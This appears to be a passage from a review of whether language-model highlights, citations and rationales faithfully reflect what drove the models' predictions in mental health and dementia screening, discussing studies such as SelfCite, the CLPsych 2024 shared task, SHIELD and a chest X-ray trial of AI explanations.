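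Jacovi and Goldberg looked for such codes by training another network to predict a system's output from the positions of its highlights alone. For film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, the network was right 69.1% of the time with the jointly trained design and 54.2% with FRESH. For news topics, where guessing gives 25%, the figures were 41.4% and 35.4%. The positions therefore contained information about the label, although this doesn't prove that the classifiers used it. The pattern could also arise without a code, for example if angry reviewers put their verdict first.

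FRESH leaked less than joint training on four of the five datasets with results for both, possibly because its selector gets no reward for helping the classifier. But its support model learns the labels from full texts, so the importance scores can already reflect a decision. The classifier can also learn any pattern in the extracts it receives. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that only a selector with no knowledge of the task could act as a neutral summariser, and they knew of no such system.

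They propose a different order, predict-select-verify. The model first labels the full text. A selector then looks for highlights that lead the same model to the same label when it sees nothing else. Because the label comes first, the highlights can't influence it or lower accuracy. If the therapy question alone had caused the referral, a highlight of the woman's symptoms would probably fail this check. But the check is a pass-or-fail version of sufficiency, so it has the same weakness with redundant evidence. A model that outputs "refer" when given either the question or the symptoms alone would pass with the symptoms highlighted, even though the question would also have been enough.

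### Training a model to name the words that matter

Select-then-predict systems need a separate classifier for each task. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, instead trained general language models to give better self-explanations. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

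For each training text, they found the most influential word by occlusion, replacing each word in turn with "[REDACTED]". They used that word to build three kinds of target explanation, in which the model had to name the word, redact it, or replace it with one that would suit the second most likely label. They trained each model on 50,000 examples of one kind of explanation for one task.

The test used new texts and counted how often applying the explanation changed the model's label. These are the results for the larger model, before and after training:

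| Task | Naming the word | Redacting the word | Replacing the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 14.0% → 25.5% | 11.0% → 20.4% | 30.3% → 59.5% |
| Sentence pairs | 17.7% → 29.9% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 24.3% → 19.2% |
| News topics | 18.5% → 28.1% | 14.9% → 26.5% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Across both models, the score rose in 15 of 18 combinations. Most labels don't depend on a single word, so a score of 25.5% is better than it sounds. In a sample of 1,000 tweets, redacting the word that occlusion picked changed the larger model's label only 30.4% of the time. Since there were only two possible labels, redacting a different word in any tweet should not have raised that rate.

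Some of the improvement carried over to explanations the models weren't trained to give. After training on naming words in tweets, the larger model also got better at redacting and replacing words in them. Its naming of words improved on other tasks, by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news topics. Its successful explanations for news included "Iraq" and "Google", so it hadn't simply memorised a list of emotional words. Training on redaction or replacement didn't reliably help with new tasks.

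When the models could name any number of words, the larger one's score on tweets rose from 23.4% to 43.5%. Longer lists change more labels regardless of which words they contain, but the trained models also did better when Doi and colleagues compared lists of equal length.

Part of these gains may have arisen because training made the model less sure of its labels. Removing almost any word would then change the labels more often, and the explanations would seem more faithful. Learning to name words reduced the larger model's accuracy from 81.5% to 59.7% on news topics and from 81.4% to 65.3% on sentence pairs, although accuracy rose on tweets. Doi and colleagues considered the remaining accuracy sufficient for their test. They reported no control that redacted random words, which would have shown how much any loss of certainty contributed to the gains.

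#### Inherited errors

The training targets can be no better than the attribution method that produced them. Occlusion misses redundant evidence. If either of two symptoms would be enough for a referral, removing one has little effect because the other remains. A model trained on occlusion results would therefore learn to leave out both symptoms and name some word with a tiny effect. The test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it redacts words in the same way as occlusion. A fair test would need to use a different kind of edit or remove words in groups.

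Random errors in the training labels are less of a concern. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity. On one measure, the models' descriptions scored slightly higher than the labels they had learned from (up to 45.6 compared with 43.3), which the researchers attribute to noise in the labels. Training on many examples can average out noise, but it can't correct a mistake that the attribution method makes every time.

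In a task closer to screening, Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B to predict whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed, and what the new answer would be. It was completely right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. A Llama model trained on the same examples about Qwen reached 58.1%. Qwen's advantage may come simply from having the same knowledge as the model it describes, since it is easier for a model to predict an answer that it would give itself.

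In this experiment, the trained copy explained the original Qwen, which stayed unchanged. This avoids Tulu's loss of accuracy, but a service would have to run two models. The training covered only hints such as "Hint: A", so a screening service would have to know about the therapy question before it could train a model to report that question's influence. Li and colleagues warn that high-stakes uses need more rigorous checks than a model's own description.

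### Rewarding citations that affect the answer

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, apply a similar idea to citations. Their model answers questions about long documents and cites sentences after each statement. The reward for a set of cited sentences $E$ from a document $C$ is

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

where $r$ is the statement and $C \setminus E$ is the document without the cited sentences. The reward is high if the model would still make the statement after reading only the citations, but not after reading everything else. It combines sufficiency and comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale, and the score for the full document cancels out.

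This reward handles redundant evidence better than occlusion does. Suppose two sentences in an interview each show that a woman sleeps badly. If the model cites only one, the statement might have a probability of 0.40 given that sentence alone and 0.38 given the rest of the interview, for a reward of 0.05. If it cites both, the probabilities might be 0.42 and 0.05, for a reward of 2.13.

Training a model to prefer high-reward citations can also encourage it to cite too much. Chuang and colleagues sampled ten sets of citations per statement, picked the one with the highest reward, and trained the model to prefer it to the original. The preferred sets tended to be slightly longer, so the model learned to write longer citations. On one set of questions, precision (the share of citations that supported their statement) was 62.9%. It was 82.3% when the researchers padded the rejected citations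 with random nearby sentences to equalise the lengths.

With this correction, training raised the overall citation score of an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1 from 73.8 to 77.9. Choosing the best of ten candidates again when the model was in use raised the score to 79.1. GPT-4o produced these scores by judging whether the cited sentences supported each statement, so they measure what Wallat and colleagues call correctness, not faithfulness. ContextCite, an attribution method that estimates each sentence's influence from 256 partial deletions, scored 68.9 on the same benchmark with a closely related model, which suggests that the benchmark measures something other than influence.

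The reward gives some reason to expect more faithful citations, but nothing forces the trained model to base a statement on the sentences it cites. The model still has the whole document as input when it writes the statement, and it adds the citations afterward.

### Three health pipelines

Three recent health systems divide the work between a language model and another component. Preiss and Chen (2024), in *Incorporating Word Count Information into Depression Risk Summary Generation*, classify the suicide risk of Reddit users, extract influential phrases with SHAP and have a second model summarise them. Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, have a language model rate 23 aspects of an interview and calculate the severity of depression from the ratings. Alili, McKane and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, classify radiology reports by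 whether a patient with cancer needs to see a bone specialist, then ask a second model for findings that support the classification. Each system secures a different link between the evidence and the output:

| System | Enforced | Tested | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preiss and Chen | The summary model receives only the extracted phrases | Whether the phrases and summaries look like good evidence of risk | The phrases drove the classifier |
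| Lee and colleagues | The severity estimate comes only from the 23 ratings | Whether 12 of the ratings agree with outside measures | Each rating rests on what the patient said about that aspect |
| Alili and colleagues | The second model is told which class to support | Whether its terms resemble an expert's | The findings it cites influenced the classifier |

#### Suicide risk

Only the first of the three systems measures which words affected the classifier, but Preiss and Chen didn't check SHAP's phrases with a separate deletion test.

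Later steps also weaken the connection between the highlights and the prediction. The system fills gaps between influential words, discards very short phrases and keeps the longest of the rest, up to a limit. A short phrase with a large effect could never reach the summary model, Mistral 7B. The best classifier's input also included notes that software had added to the posts, such as "High emotional sadness". If such a note raised the predicted risk, no phrase in the user's own words could show it.

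The authors read 136 of the highlights and found 88% acceptable, while 6% didn't seem relevant to suicide risk. This measures how plausible the highlights are. Faithful highlights would probably include some bad reasons, because the classifier chose the correct one of four equally common risk levels only 51% of the time.

#### Depression severity

Lee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B rate the DAIC-WOZ interviews from 0 to 10 on eight symptoms, five features of language and ten habits of thought, such as catastrophising. A linear regression then used these ratings to predict each person's score on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. Like Shen's concept probe, the regression adds up weighted factors, so its arithmetic shows exactly how the ratings produced the estimate.

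This structure didn't reduce accuracy. The average error was 2.91 points on 46 test interviews and 2.86 on 86 interviews from a related collection, compared with 3.51 and 3.87 when the researchers based the estimate on a single rating of overall severity.

The link from the interview to the ratings is much less certain. Seven of the eight symptom ratings correlated with people's own answers on the questionnaire, and three of the four language ratings correlated with word counts. The fourth language rating, for self-focused language, was 8 for 137 of the 140 people. The researchers had no outside measure to check the ratings of habits of thought against.

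Even a good correlation doesn't show which words produced a rating. The model also read the questions asked by Ellie, the animated interviewer, and those questions can give away a diagnosis. A question about therapy could raise the rating for sleep problems, which would then correlate with the questionnaire because depressed people often sleep badly. A clinician couldn't see this because the system doesn't highlight any phrases. A simple test would be to remove Ellie's side of the interview and compare the ratings.

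The researchers ranked the 23 factors by the correlation between each rating and the final estimate, which was highest for depressed mood (0.89). This ranking can also mislead, because a rating with a weight near zero can still have a high correlation if it rises and falls with ratings that have large weights. To explain one patient's estimate, a service should report each rating multiplied by its weight.

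#### Referrals to a bone specialist

In SHIELD, a small model, RadBERT, sorts radiology reports into "no referral", "referral" and "high risk". It was 90% accurate on 84 test reports. Llama 3.1 8B then receives the report and RadBERT's class, and is told to identify findings that support that class. For "no referral", the prompt asks for findings that would support not referring the patient. Alili and colleagues say they wanted explanations that match clinicians' reasoning, not a description of how RadBERT works internally.

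Llama therefore has to justify whatever class it receives. RadBERT's final version put 4 of 29 ordinary referrals in the high-risk class, and for these Llama's instructions were to find signs of an emergency. The explanation might also describe reasoning that RadBERT couldn't have done, because RadBERT reads long reports in overlapping windows of 512 tokens, while Llama reads the whole report and can connect findings that never appeared in the same window.

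The evaluation compared 74 terms supplied by an orthopaedic expert with 199 terms from Llama's explanations, and 13 appeared in both lists. A second comparison found many near-matches in meaning, such as "femoral head" and "femur". Llama could produce all of these terms even if none of them had affected RadBERT.

SHIELD includes the first two steps of predict-select-verify but not the verification step. Running RadBERT on only the findings that Llama cites would add that step, and running it on the report without those findings would show whether RadBERT needed them to make its prediction.

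## What studies of mental health and dementia screening show

Screening researchers usually judge a model's highlights by comparing them with phrases that clinicians marked. Some also check whether the highlights occur in the transcript and whether the model chooses the same ones when it runs again. These checks can reveal bad highlights, but most don't test whether changing the input changes the prediction, so they can't establish what the prediction was based on.

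### Finding evidence of suicide risk

In 2024, the organisers of CLPsych, a workshop on language technology and clinical psychology, asked research teams to find evidence of suicide risk in Reddit posts. *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 125 users of a forum about suicidal thoughts. Experts had already rated each user's risk as low, moderate or severe. The systems received this rating along with the user's posts and had to highlight the phrases that supported it. Two graduate students in clinical psychology, trained by a senior psychologist, shared the work of marking the same 162 posts by hand. Both students marked 13 of the posts, and their highlights agreed almost completely (F1 of 0.96, with credit for partial overlap).

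The main score was recall, which measures how much of the students' evidence a system found:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\,\max_{h \in H} R(e,h)$$

Here $E$ is the set of phrases the students marked and $H$ is the set the system highlighted. $R(e,h)$ is a similarity score that compares words by meaning, so a close paraphrase also earns credit. Fourteen of the fifteen teams scored between 0.850 and 0.944. It's hard to tell how much skill these high scores required, because the published results include no baseline of phrases chosen at random from the same posts.

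A system can also raise its recall by highlighting too much. The organisers therefore calculated an adjusted score too. When a system's highlights are longer than the students', its recall is multiplied by the length of the students' highlights divided by the length of its own. If the students marked 20 words and a system found them all by highlighting 80, its recall of 1 would fall to 0.25. Two teams had the same recall of 0.910, but their adjusted scores were 0.742 and 0.197. The second team must typically have highlighted four or five times as much text as the students did. The team with the highest recall fell to 0.489, and the team with the best adjusted score, 0.784, had ranked twelfth on recall.

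The systems mostly used small open models because the data agreement banned sending the posts to outside companies. Some of these models corrected users' typing errors while copying text, so most teams matched the output back to the original posts. Two teams used formal grammars to restrict what the model could write. These steps help ensure that the highlighted phrases come from the posts (groundedness), but they don't affect whether the phrases reflect the evidence behind the model's prediction (faithfulness).

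The task couldn't measure faithfulness, because the systems were looking for reasons to support somebody else's rating, not explaining predictions of their own. Chim and colleagues caution that the evidence doesn't amount to an explanation of suicide risk. Preiss and Chen used SHAP to find the phrases that influenced their own classifier, and came second to last on recall. The scoring didn't take into account whether those phrases reflected the classifier.

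Examples in *A Dual-Prompting for Interpretable Mental Health Language Models* (Jeon, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) suggest that the phrases a model highlights can easily shift with the role it is given. The team told MentaLLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on mental health posts, to act as different kinds of expert. It tended to pick statements of self-dislike as a psychologist, break-ups and isolation as a counsellor, and anxiety and past abuse as a psychiatrist. It also highlighted, as evidence of suicide risk, a sentence that praised the forum. The team didn't count how often any of this happened, but a clinician who read only one version could easily mistake what the prompt emphasised for what mattered most in the post.

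### Explaining signs of depression

Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025), in *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, asked models to make the judgement as well as explain it. Mental health professionals read 1,017 social media posts, averaging about 91 words, marked the phrases that expressed depression and assigned them to 12 symptoms. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all well behind the leading models of late 2026, then decided whether each post showed signs of depression and explained why. The prompts either contained worked examples or didn't:

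| Model | Worked examples | Experts' phrases found | Symptoms (F1) | Coherence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.618 | 0.546 | 4.93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 0.578 | 0.587 | 4.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 0.464 | 0.588 | 4.94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 0.454 | 0.592 | 4.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.569 | 0.626 | 4.93 |

Bolegave and Bhattacharya use "faithfulness" to mean the share of experts' phrases that a model finds. This is faithfulness to the evidence in the post, much as summarisation researchers call a summary faithful when it is true to its source. That usage is legitimate, but a clinician asking why the model reached its answer needs a different property.

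Even as a measure of agreement with experts, the share can be raised by quoting too much, as recall could in the suicide-risk task. In one published example, the experts marked five phrases in a short post by someone who could "barely function at all". Claude's explanation quoted all five, but also nearly everything else in the post. Explanations written without worked examples were often longer, which may be why GPT-4.1 found more of the experts' phrases when it had no examples.

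The combined quality score hides some of these differences. It weights the phrases at 0.3, the symptoms at 0.4 and coherence at 0.3. GPT-4.1 judged the coherence of every model's explanations, including its own. Every model scored close to 5 out of 5, so coherence added almost 0.30 to each total and barely distinguished the models. When given no examples, GPT-4.1 had a total of 0.70, over two fifths of which came from coherence.

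### Why agreement with experts measures plausibility

An overlap score compares the model's highlights with the experts'. It doesn't account for how the model reached its prediction, so the unfaithful highlights in the invented screening case would get a perfect score.

An experiment by Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024), in *Explainable depression symptom detection in social media*, shows that this is more than a theoretical worry. They trained several systems to decide whether a Reddit post contained a symptom of depression and, if so, to copy out the evidence. In one system, a model called WT5 did both jobs. In another, BERT classified the posts, and a separate model, T5, picked out evidence in those that BERT had flagged. T5 had no access to BERT's computation. Bao and colleagues compared the results with phrases that annotators had marked in two collections, BDI-Sen and PsySym, using an F1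 score over individual words:

| Training and test posts | WT5 does both jobs | BERT classifies, T5 explains |
|---|---|---|
| BDI-Sen | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| PsySym | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Both collections | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Average over all five set-ups | 0.40 | 0.40 |

On average, T5, which explained another model's decisions, matched the annotators as well as the model that explained its own. The researchers also paired T5 with two other classifiers, and the overlap scores on the combined posts were almost identical (0.45 and 0.46). T5 finds evidence from the post alone, so it would give the same explanation whichever classifier had flagged the post. If the classifiers relied on different evidence, that explanation couldn't be right for all of them, but the overlap score wouldn't detect the error.

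The score also depends heavily on which dataset's marked passages a model was trained on. On PsySym posts, WT5 scored 0.47 after training on PsySym and 0.10 after training on BDI-Sen. Its F1 for classifying the same posts fell much less, from 0.98 to 0.87. PsySym posts are about four times as long as those in BDI-Sen and usually have only one marked passage, so a model can easily choose a different sentence that supports the label equally well.

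Asking experts to judge the highlights directly avoids this last problem. Two psychologists and a speech therapist read 209 of WT5's explanations and found 73%, 53% and 77% of them relevant. All three accepted 86 and rejected 25, but they disagreed on the rest, almost half. A highlight counted as relevant if it provided evidence of a symptom in the post. The experts could judge this without knowing anything about WT5, so their ratings again measure plausibility. In *PIFU*, Priyadarshana, Senanayake and Liang propose a similar rating scheme for clinicians but deliberately leave the ratings out of their measure of faithfulness.

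Overlap can still be indirect evidence of faithfulness, because an accurate model probably uses some of the same signs as clinicians. But this assumes the model has no shortcut, such as the therapy question.

### Whether models repeat their evidence

Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, tested whether the models' evidence was in the transcript and whether it stayed the same across runs and models. These tests did not require expert highlights. The 111 participants were English speakers with a median age of 62, who recorded themselves in Scotland during the Covid-19 lockdown, talking about daily life for a minute or two. Each also completed the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, a questionnaire that gives separate scores from 0 to 21 for anxiety and depression.

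Three small models, Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), estimated both scores from transcripts that averaged 152 words. The researchers prompted the models to look for emotional and linguistic signs, predict the scores and list the keywords that had influenced each prediction. They ran each model three times on a human transcript and on three automatic transcripts produced by the speech recogniser Whisper.

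| Model | Anxiety keywords in the transcript | Depression keywords in the transcript | Overlap of depression keywords between runs | Consistency of scores between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 0.62 | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Phi-4 | 93.0% | 94.3% | 0.38 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 | 77.4% | 80.8% | 0.21 | 0.36 to 0.82 |

The keyword results come from the human transcripts. The last column covers all four kinds of transcript and gives the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if every run produces the same differences between speakers. Llama's consistency was 0.75 for anxiety and 0.82 for depression on human transcripts, but it fell sharply on transcripts from the smallest version of Whisper, where about one word in ten was wrong.

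#### What the groundedness figures leave open

Llama often listed clinical labels, such as "lack of motivation" and "social withdrawal", instead of the speaker's words. The prompt gives "lack of motivation" as an example of a sign of depression, so Llama may have copied it. A clinician could mistake such a label for a quotation. The label might still be a fair summary of what the speaker meant, so a groundedness failure doesn't prove that the model invented the symptom.

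For Gemma and Phi-4, at least 93% of keywords passed, but the check was lenient. It accepted near matches and any keyword whose letters appeared in the transcript, even inside another word, so "ill" would pass if the speaker had said "still". A keyword can also occur in the opposite sense, as "worried" does in "I'm not worried". Longer quotations would make both problems less likely.

#### Two kinds of agreement that can't be subtracted

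Different models gave similar scores but cited different words. Correlations between their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.87, while the overlap between their keywords was only 0.22 to 0.25 for anxiety and 0.07 to 0.17 for depression. Loweimi and colleagues subtract the overlap from the correlation and report a gap of 0.5 to 0.7, which they take as a sign that the models' predictions agree far more than their explanations do.

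The subtraction has no clear meaning, because the two numbers measure different things. Keyword overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of keywords on both lists divided by the number on either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose two models each list five keywords for the same speaker and have two in common. Together they list eight different keywords, so the index is 2/8, or 0.25, although each model shares 40% of its list with the other. Trivial differences in wording can lower the index further, because an exact comparison counts "awake by four" and "awake by four most mornings" as two unrelated keywords. The study describes allowing for near matches when it checks groundedness, but not when it calculates this index.

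The correlation compares how two models rank the speakers and ignores how far apart the models' scores are. If one model gives three people anxiety scores of 3, 6 and 11 and another gives them 8, 11 and 16, the correlation is 1 even though the models never give the same person the same score. The correlation and the Jaccard index also have different baselines. Two unrelated sets of scores would have a correlation near 0 on average, while two lists of five words picked at random from 150 would have a Jaccard index of about 0.02. A Jaccard index of 0.25 is therefore well above chance, but we can't tell whether it represents more or less agreement than a correlation of 0.87.

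A fairer comparison uses the same overlap scale for repeat runs of one model and for different models. Between runs of the same model, anxiety keywords overlapped by 0.41 to 0.67 and depression keywords by 0.21 to 0.62. Keywords from different models overlapped less, so the models seem to differ in the evidence they cite by more than the random variation in each one's output. For Llama's depression keywords, though, much of the disagreement with other models (an average overlap of 0.12) also appeared between its own runs (0.21).

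Two models can cite different evidence and both be faithful. If a woman reports early waking, exhaustion and loss of interest, one model might rely on the first two and another on the third, and both might give her a score of 12. Their keywords would have nothing in common, but each list could accurately describe what its model used. Repeating the same keywords doesn't show that they affected the prediction either. A model might cite worry every time because people expect anxious speakers to worry.

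Loweimi and colleagues recommend trusting only keywords that recur across runs or models. This would remove some random keywords, but it could also favor those that sound most natural in an explanation. Agreement between models is also weak evidence of accuracy. On human transcripts, Phi-4's and Gemma's anxiety scores correlated at 0.87 with each other but at less than 0.48 with the speakers' own questionnaire answers. The questionnaire is an imperfect measure, which lowers the correlation with those answers, but the models may also share some systematic errors.

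#### The case of "erm"

"Erm" was at the top of Phi-4's list of anxiety keywords and featured prominently in the other models' lists. The speakers were mostly older people, and Loweimi and colleagues cite earlier work that links hesitation in such speakers to arousal rather than anxiety. If Phi-4 treated every "erm" as a sign of anxiety, it would overestimate the anxiety of people who often hesitate for other reasons.

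Whisper provided an accidental test, because it tends to leave out fillers. These are the correlations between the models' anxiety scores and the questionnaire:

| Transcript | Word errors | Phi-4 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0% | 0.469 | 0.476 | 0.451 |
| Whisper Large | 8.6% | 0.430 | 0.451 | 0.429 |
| Whisper Medium | 9.3% | 0.496 | 0.443 | 0.346 |
| Whisper Small | 10.1% | 0.503 | 0.409 | 0.338 |

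Phi-4 did better on the worst transcripts than on the human ones. The researchers conclude that Whisper had removed the fillers that were misleading the model. If so, highlighting "erm" would faithfully show that the model had relied on a bad reason, which is what a clinician would want a highlight to do.

The results are suggestive at best. Phi-4's correlation rose by only 0.034, and with 111 speakers the standard error of such a difference is roughly 0.05. The correlation fell on the Whisper Large transcripts, although the loss of fillers should have helped there too. Gemma and Llama also cited "erm", but their correlations fell with all three versions of Whisper.

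Whisper also changed much more than the fillers. Only about half of its errors were deletions, and the rest were wrong or added words. A test that isolates the effect of deleting fillers would remove "erm" from the human transcripts, change nothing else, and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of other short words.

It would also have to measure whether Phi-4's anxiety scores fall when the fillers are removed, and whether they fall most for the people who used them most. Both should happen if "erm" had been raising the scores, which is what faithfulness depends on. A correlation with the questionnaire measures only whether the scores became more accurate. The study reports that the scores moved by an average of 0.7 to 0.9 points between human and automatic transcripts, but not in which direction.

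Finally, the models' prompt included an instruction to look for hesitation markers, with "erm" as the first example. Phi-4 may have listed "erm" because of this instruction, whether or not the word affected the score. The instruction may equally have caused Phi-4 to use "erm" in scoring, in which case a different prompt could remove the problem.

### Symptoms and coping in missed cases

In the study described in the first section, Zhu and colleagues looked for patterns in the reasons a model gave when it missed a disorder. Their 555 interviews didn't ask directly about symptoms. Separate diagnostic interviews had identified at least one current disorder in 286 participants, an anxiety disorder in 150, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 125 and major depression in 81.

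None of the five models was a strong screener. GPT-4.1 Mini had the best accuracy for both depression (86%) and anxiety (72%), but always answering "No" would have been 85% accurate for depression and 73% accurate for anxiety.

The researchers then counted certain words in GPT-4.1 Mini's rationales. One list contained symptoms, another contained signs of impaired functioning, and a third contained what they call protective context, such as coping, support from others and an ability to carry on as normal. For people who did have the disorder, they compared the rationales for cases the model caught with those for cases it missed. Of twelve comparisons, five were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing:

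| Disorder | Words counted | Average in caught cases | Average in missed cases | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Symptoms | 3.52 | 4.20 | 0.33 |
| Anxiety | Protective context | 0.74 | 1.28 | 0.27 |
| Depression | Impaired functioning | 0.57 | 0.16 | −0.34 |
| PTSD | Symptoms | 4.67 | 6.34 | 0.53 |
| Any disorder | Symptoms | 4.07 | 2.83 | −0.39 |

The effect size is the rank-biserial correlation, which is the chance that a randomly chosen missed case has a higher count than a randomly chosen caught case, minus the chance that it has a lower one. For PTSD symptoms, a value of 0.53 means that the missed case would have more symptom words about three times as often as it would have fewer.

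Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model often detected symptoms but gave them less weight when the person also seemed to be coping. In the invented case, this would mean answering "no referral" because the woman says that work is all right. Such a failure is plausible, and worrying because people can hold down a job while seriously ill. But the evidence on coping is limited, since missed cases had significantly more protective context only for anxiety. For PTSD, the difference was small (an effect size of 0.13) and could easily be due to chance.

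#### Absent symptoms may count as symptoms

A more serious problem with the symptom counts is that a rationale for "No" often lists symptoms the person doesn't have. In the study's own example, the model writes that there are no clear reports of "persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness, or functional impairment". Low mood, anhedonia and hopelessness are all on the list of symptom words, and the study doesn't say that its counts excluded negated mentions. If negated mentions were counted, this sentence would add three symptoms to the count for a person in whom the model had found none.

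This could explain why more symptom words went with fewer positive answers for anxiety, depression and PTSD when the researchers used the three counts together to predict the model's answer. The link was strongest for PTSD, with a standardised coefficient of −1.05. It would be odd if finding more symptoms of PTSD made a model less likely to report it, but a model could plausibly list more symptoms when ruling the disorder out.

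The list for protective context has a similar weakness, because it includes "therapy", "therapist" and "counseling" as signs of coping. A mention in a rationale that the woman used to see a therapist would therefore count as evidence that she was managing well, though a clinician might conclude the opposite.

#### Counts from the rationale, not the interview

The researchers took the counts from GPT-4.1 Mini's rationales, not the transcripts, so even perfect counts couldn't show whether people in the missed cases had talked more about coping. The model may have included a supportive family in one rationale and left out an equally supportive family in another.

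The counts predicted the model's answers (AUC 0.73 to 0.78) better than they predicted the true diagnoses (0.55 to 0.62). The researchers take this as a sign that the counts capture how the model decides. But a rationale that ends in "No" will usually read like an argument for "No", whatever caused the answer. Although the rationale came first, the model may already have been likely to answer "No" before it began to write about coping. Adding a supportive family to some transcripts and removing one from others would test whether coping changes the answer.

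### Rationales and recordings in dementia screening

For dementia, researchers often work from recordings, so the evidence can include pauses and tone of voice as well as words. Wang, Rezaii and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?*, tested whether written rationales improve the diagnosis. They mainly used Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts both sound and text, on two collections called ADReSS and LEADS. These are the AUCs for separating people with and without cognitive impairment:

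| Method | ADReSS | LEADS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen writes a rationale, then a label, after training to do so | 0.905 | 0.862 |
| A small classifier reads the untrained Qwen's internal activity, with no rationale | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| Two smaller models for text and sound, with no rationale | 0.941 | 0.963 |

Training on rationales improved Qwen's written answers, but on LEADS they were still much worse than the predictions of a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity without any rationale. Qwen's best result on ADReSS, 0.936, came from a classifier that read both the trained model's internal activity and the rationale the model had written. That model had also had extra training, so the rationale may not account for all of the improvement. Wang and colleagues also report that relying on written rationales can produce reasons that are inconsistent or have no basis in the recording.

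Qwen's training gives little reason to expect faithful rationales. A stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, received the transcript and the correct diagnosis, with instructions to explain why the diagnosis was appropriate and not to classify the person itself. Qwen then learned to imitate these explanations. They fit the diagnoses so closely that a classifier trained with them on LEADS separated the two groups perfectly. The researchers treat this as a check that the explanations fit the labels. It also means that the explanations revealed the diagnosis, which is unsurprising because Gemini was given the diagnosis before writing them.

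Most experiments in LEADS used Whisper's transcripts because they seemed to contain more information about dementia than the human ones. With BERT, the AUC was 0.962 on Whisper's transcripts and 0.941 on the human ones, though it varied enough between test groups that the difference may be due to chance. One possible reason for the higher score is that Whisper makes different mistakes when speech is unclear, and these mistakes help to identify patients. A highlighted phrase could then be grounded in the transcript and have affected the prediction even though the patient never said it.

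Some influences on a model's prediction may not appear in the transcript. Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, studied recordings of people describing a picture of a boy stealing cookies. Several standard collections for detecting Alzheimer's disease draw on such recordings, and some, including ADReSS, contain versions with the background noise reduced. Models trained on the cleaned recordings often did better on similar recordings but worse on a separate collection of 56 unprocessed ones. Applying the same noise reduction to the training and test recordings helped, which suggests that the models had partly adapted to the processing. Five language models that accept sound, including Kimi-Audio and Qwen3-Omni, also changed their predictions when the recordings had been cleaned.

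Noise reduction is unrelated to Alzheimer's disease, but it can also damage the speech, so a changed prediction doesn't prove that the model relied on noise. If the model did rely on noise, highlighted phrases couldn't show it. The model might highlight a vague description of the cookie jar, and a neurologist might agree that the description was typical of the disease, even though the prediction depended partly on how someone had processed the recording.

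## What highlights do to reviewers and what a screening service should test

A clinician who reviews a model's referrals can correct its mistakes, whether or not its highlights are faithful. To find out whether explanations help clinicians do this, researchers give them AI advice that is sometimes wrong and record their decisions. Ratings of explanations, such as those that Afolabi and colleagues collected from physicians and laypeople, can't show whether explanations help, because people may rate an explanation highly even when it leads them to the wrong decision.

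Wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in 9 of 10 studies, according to the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammogram ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest.

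### Early evidence from chest X-rays

The best-known trial of explanations, published by Jabbour and colleagues in JAMA in 2023, used images instead of text. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, as The Hospitalist reports. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The trial randomly assigned 226 of them to receive AI predictions with explanations and 231 to receive predictions alone. The explanations were heatmaps that marked the parts of a chest X-ray behind each prediction.

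*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning, reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw ordinary predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from deliberately biased models. Adding heatmaps to explain those predictions did not prevent the harm, since accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline and the small improvement could easily be due to chance.

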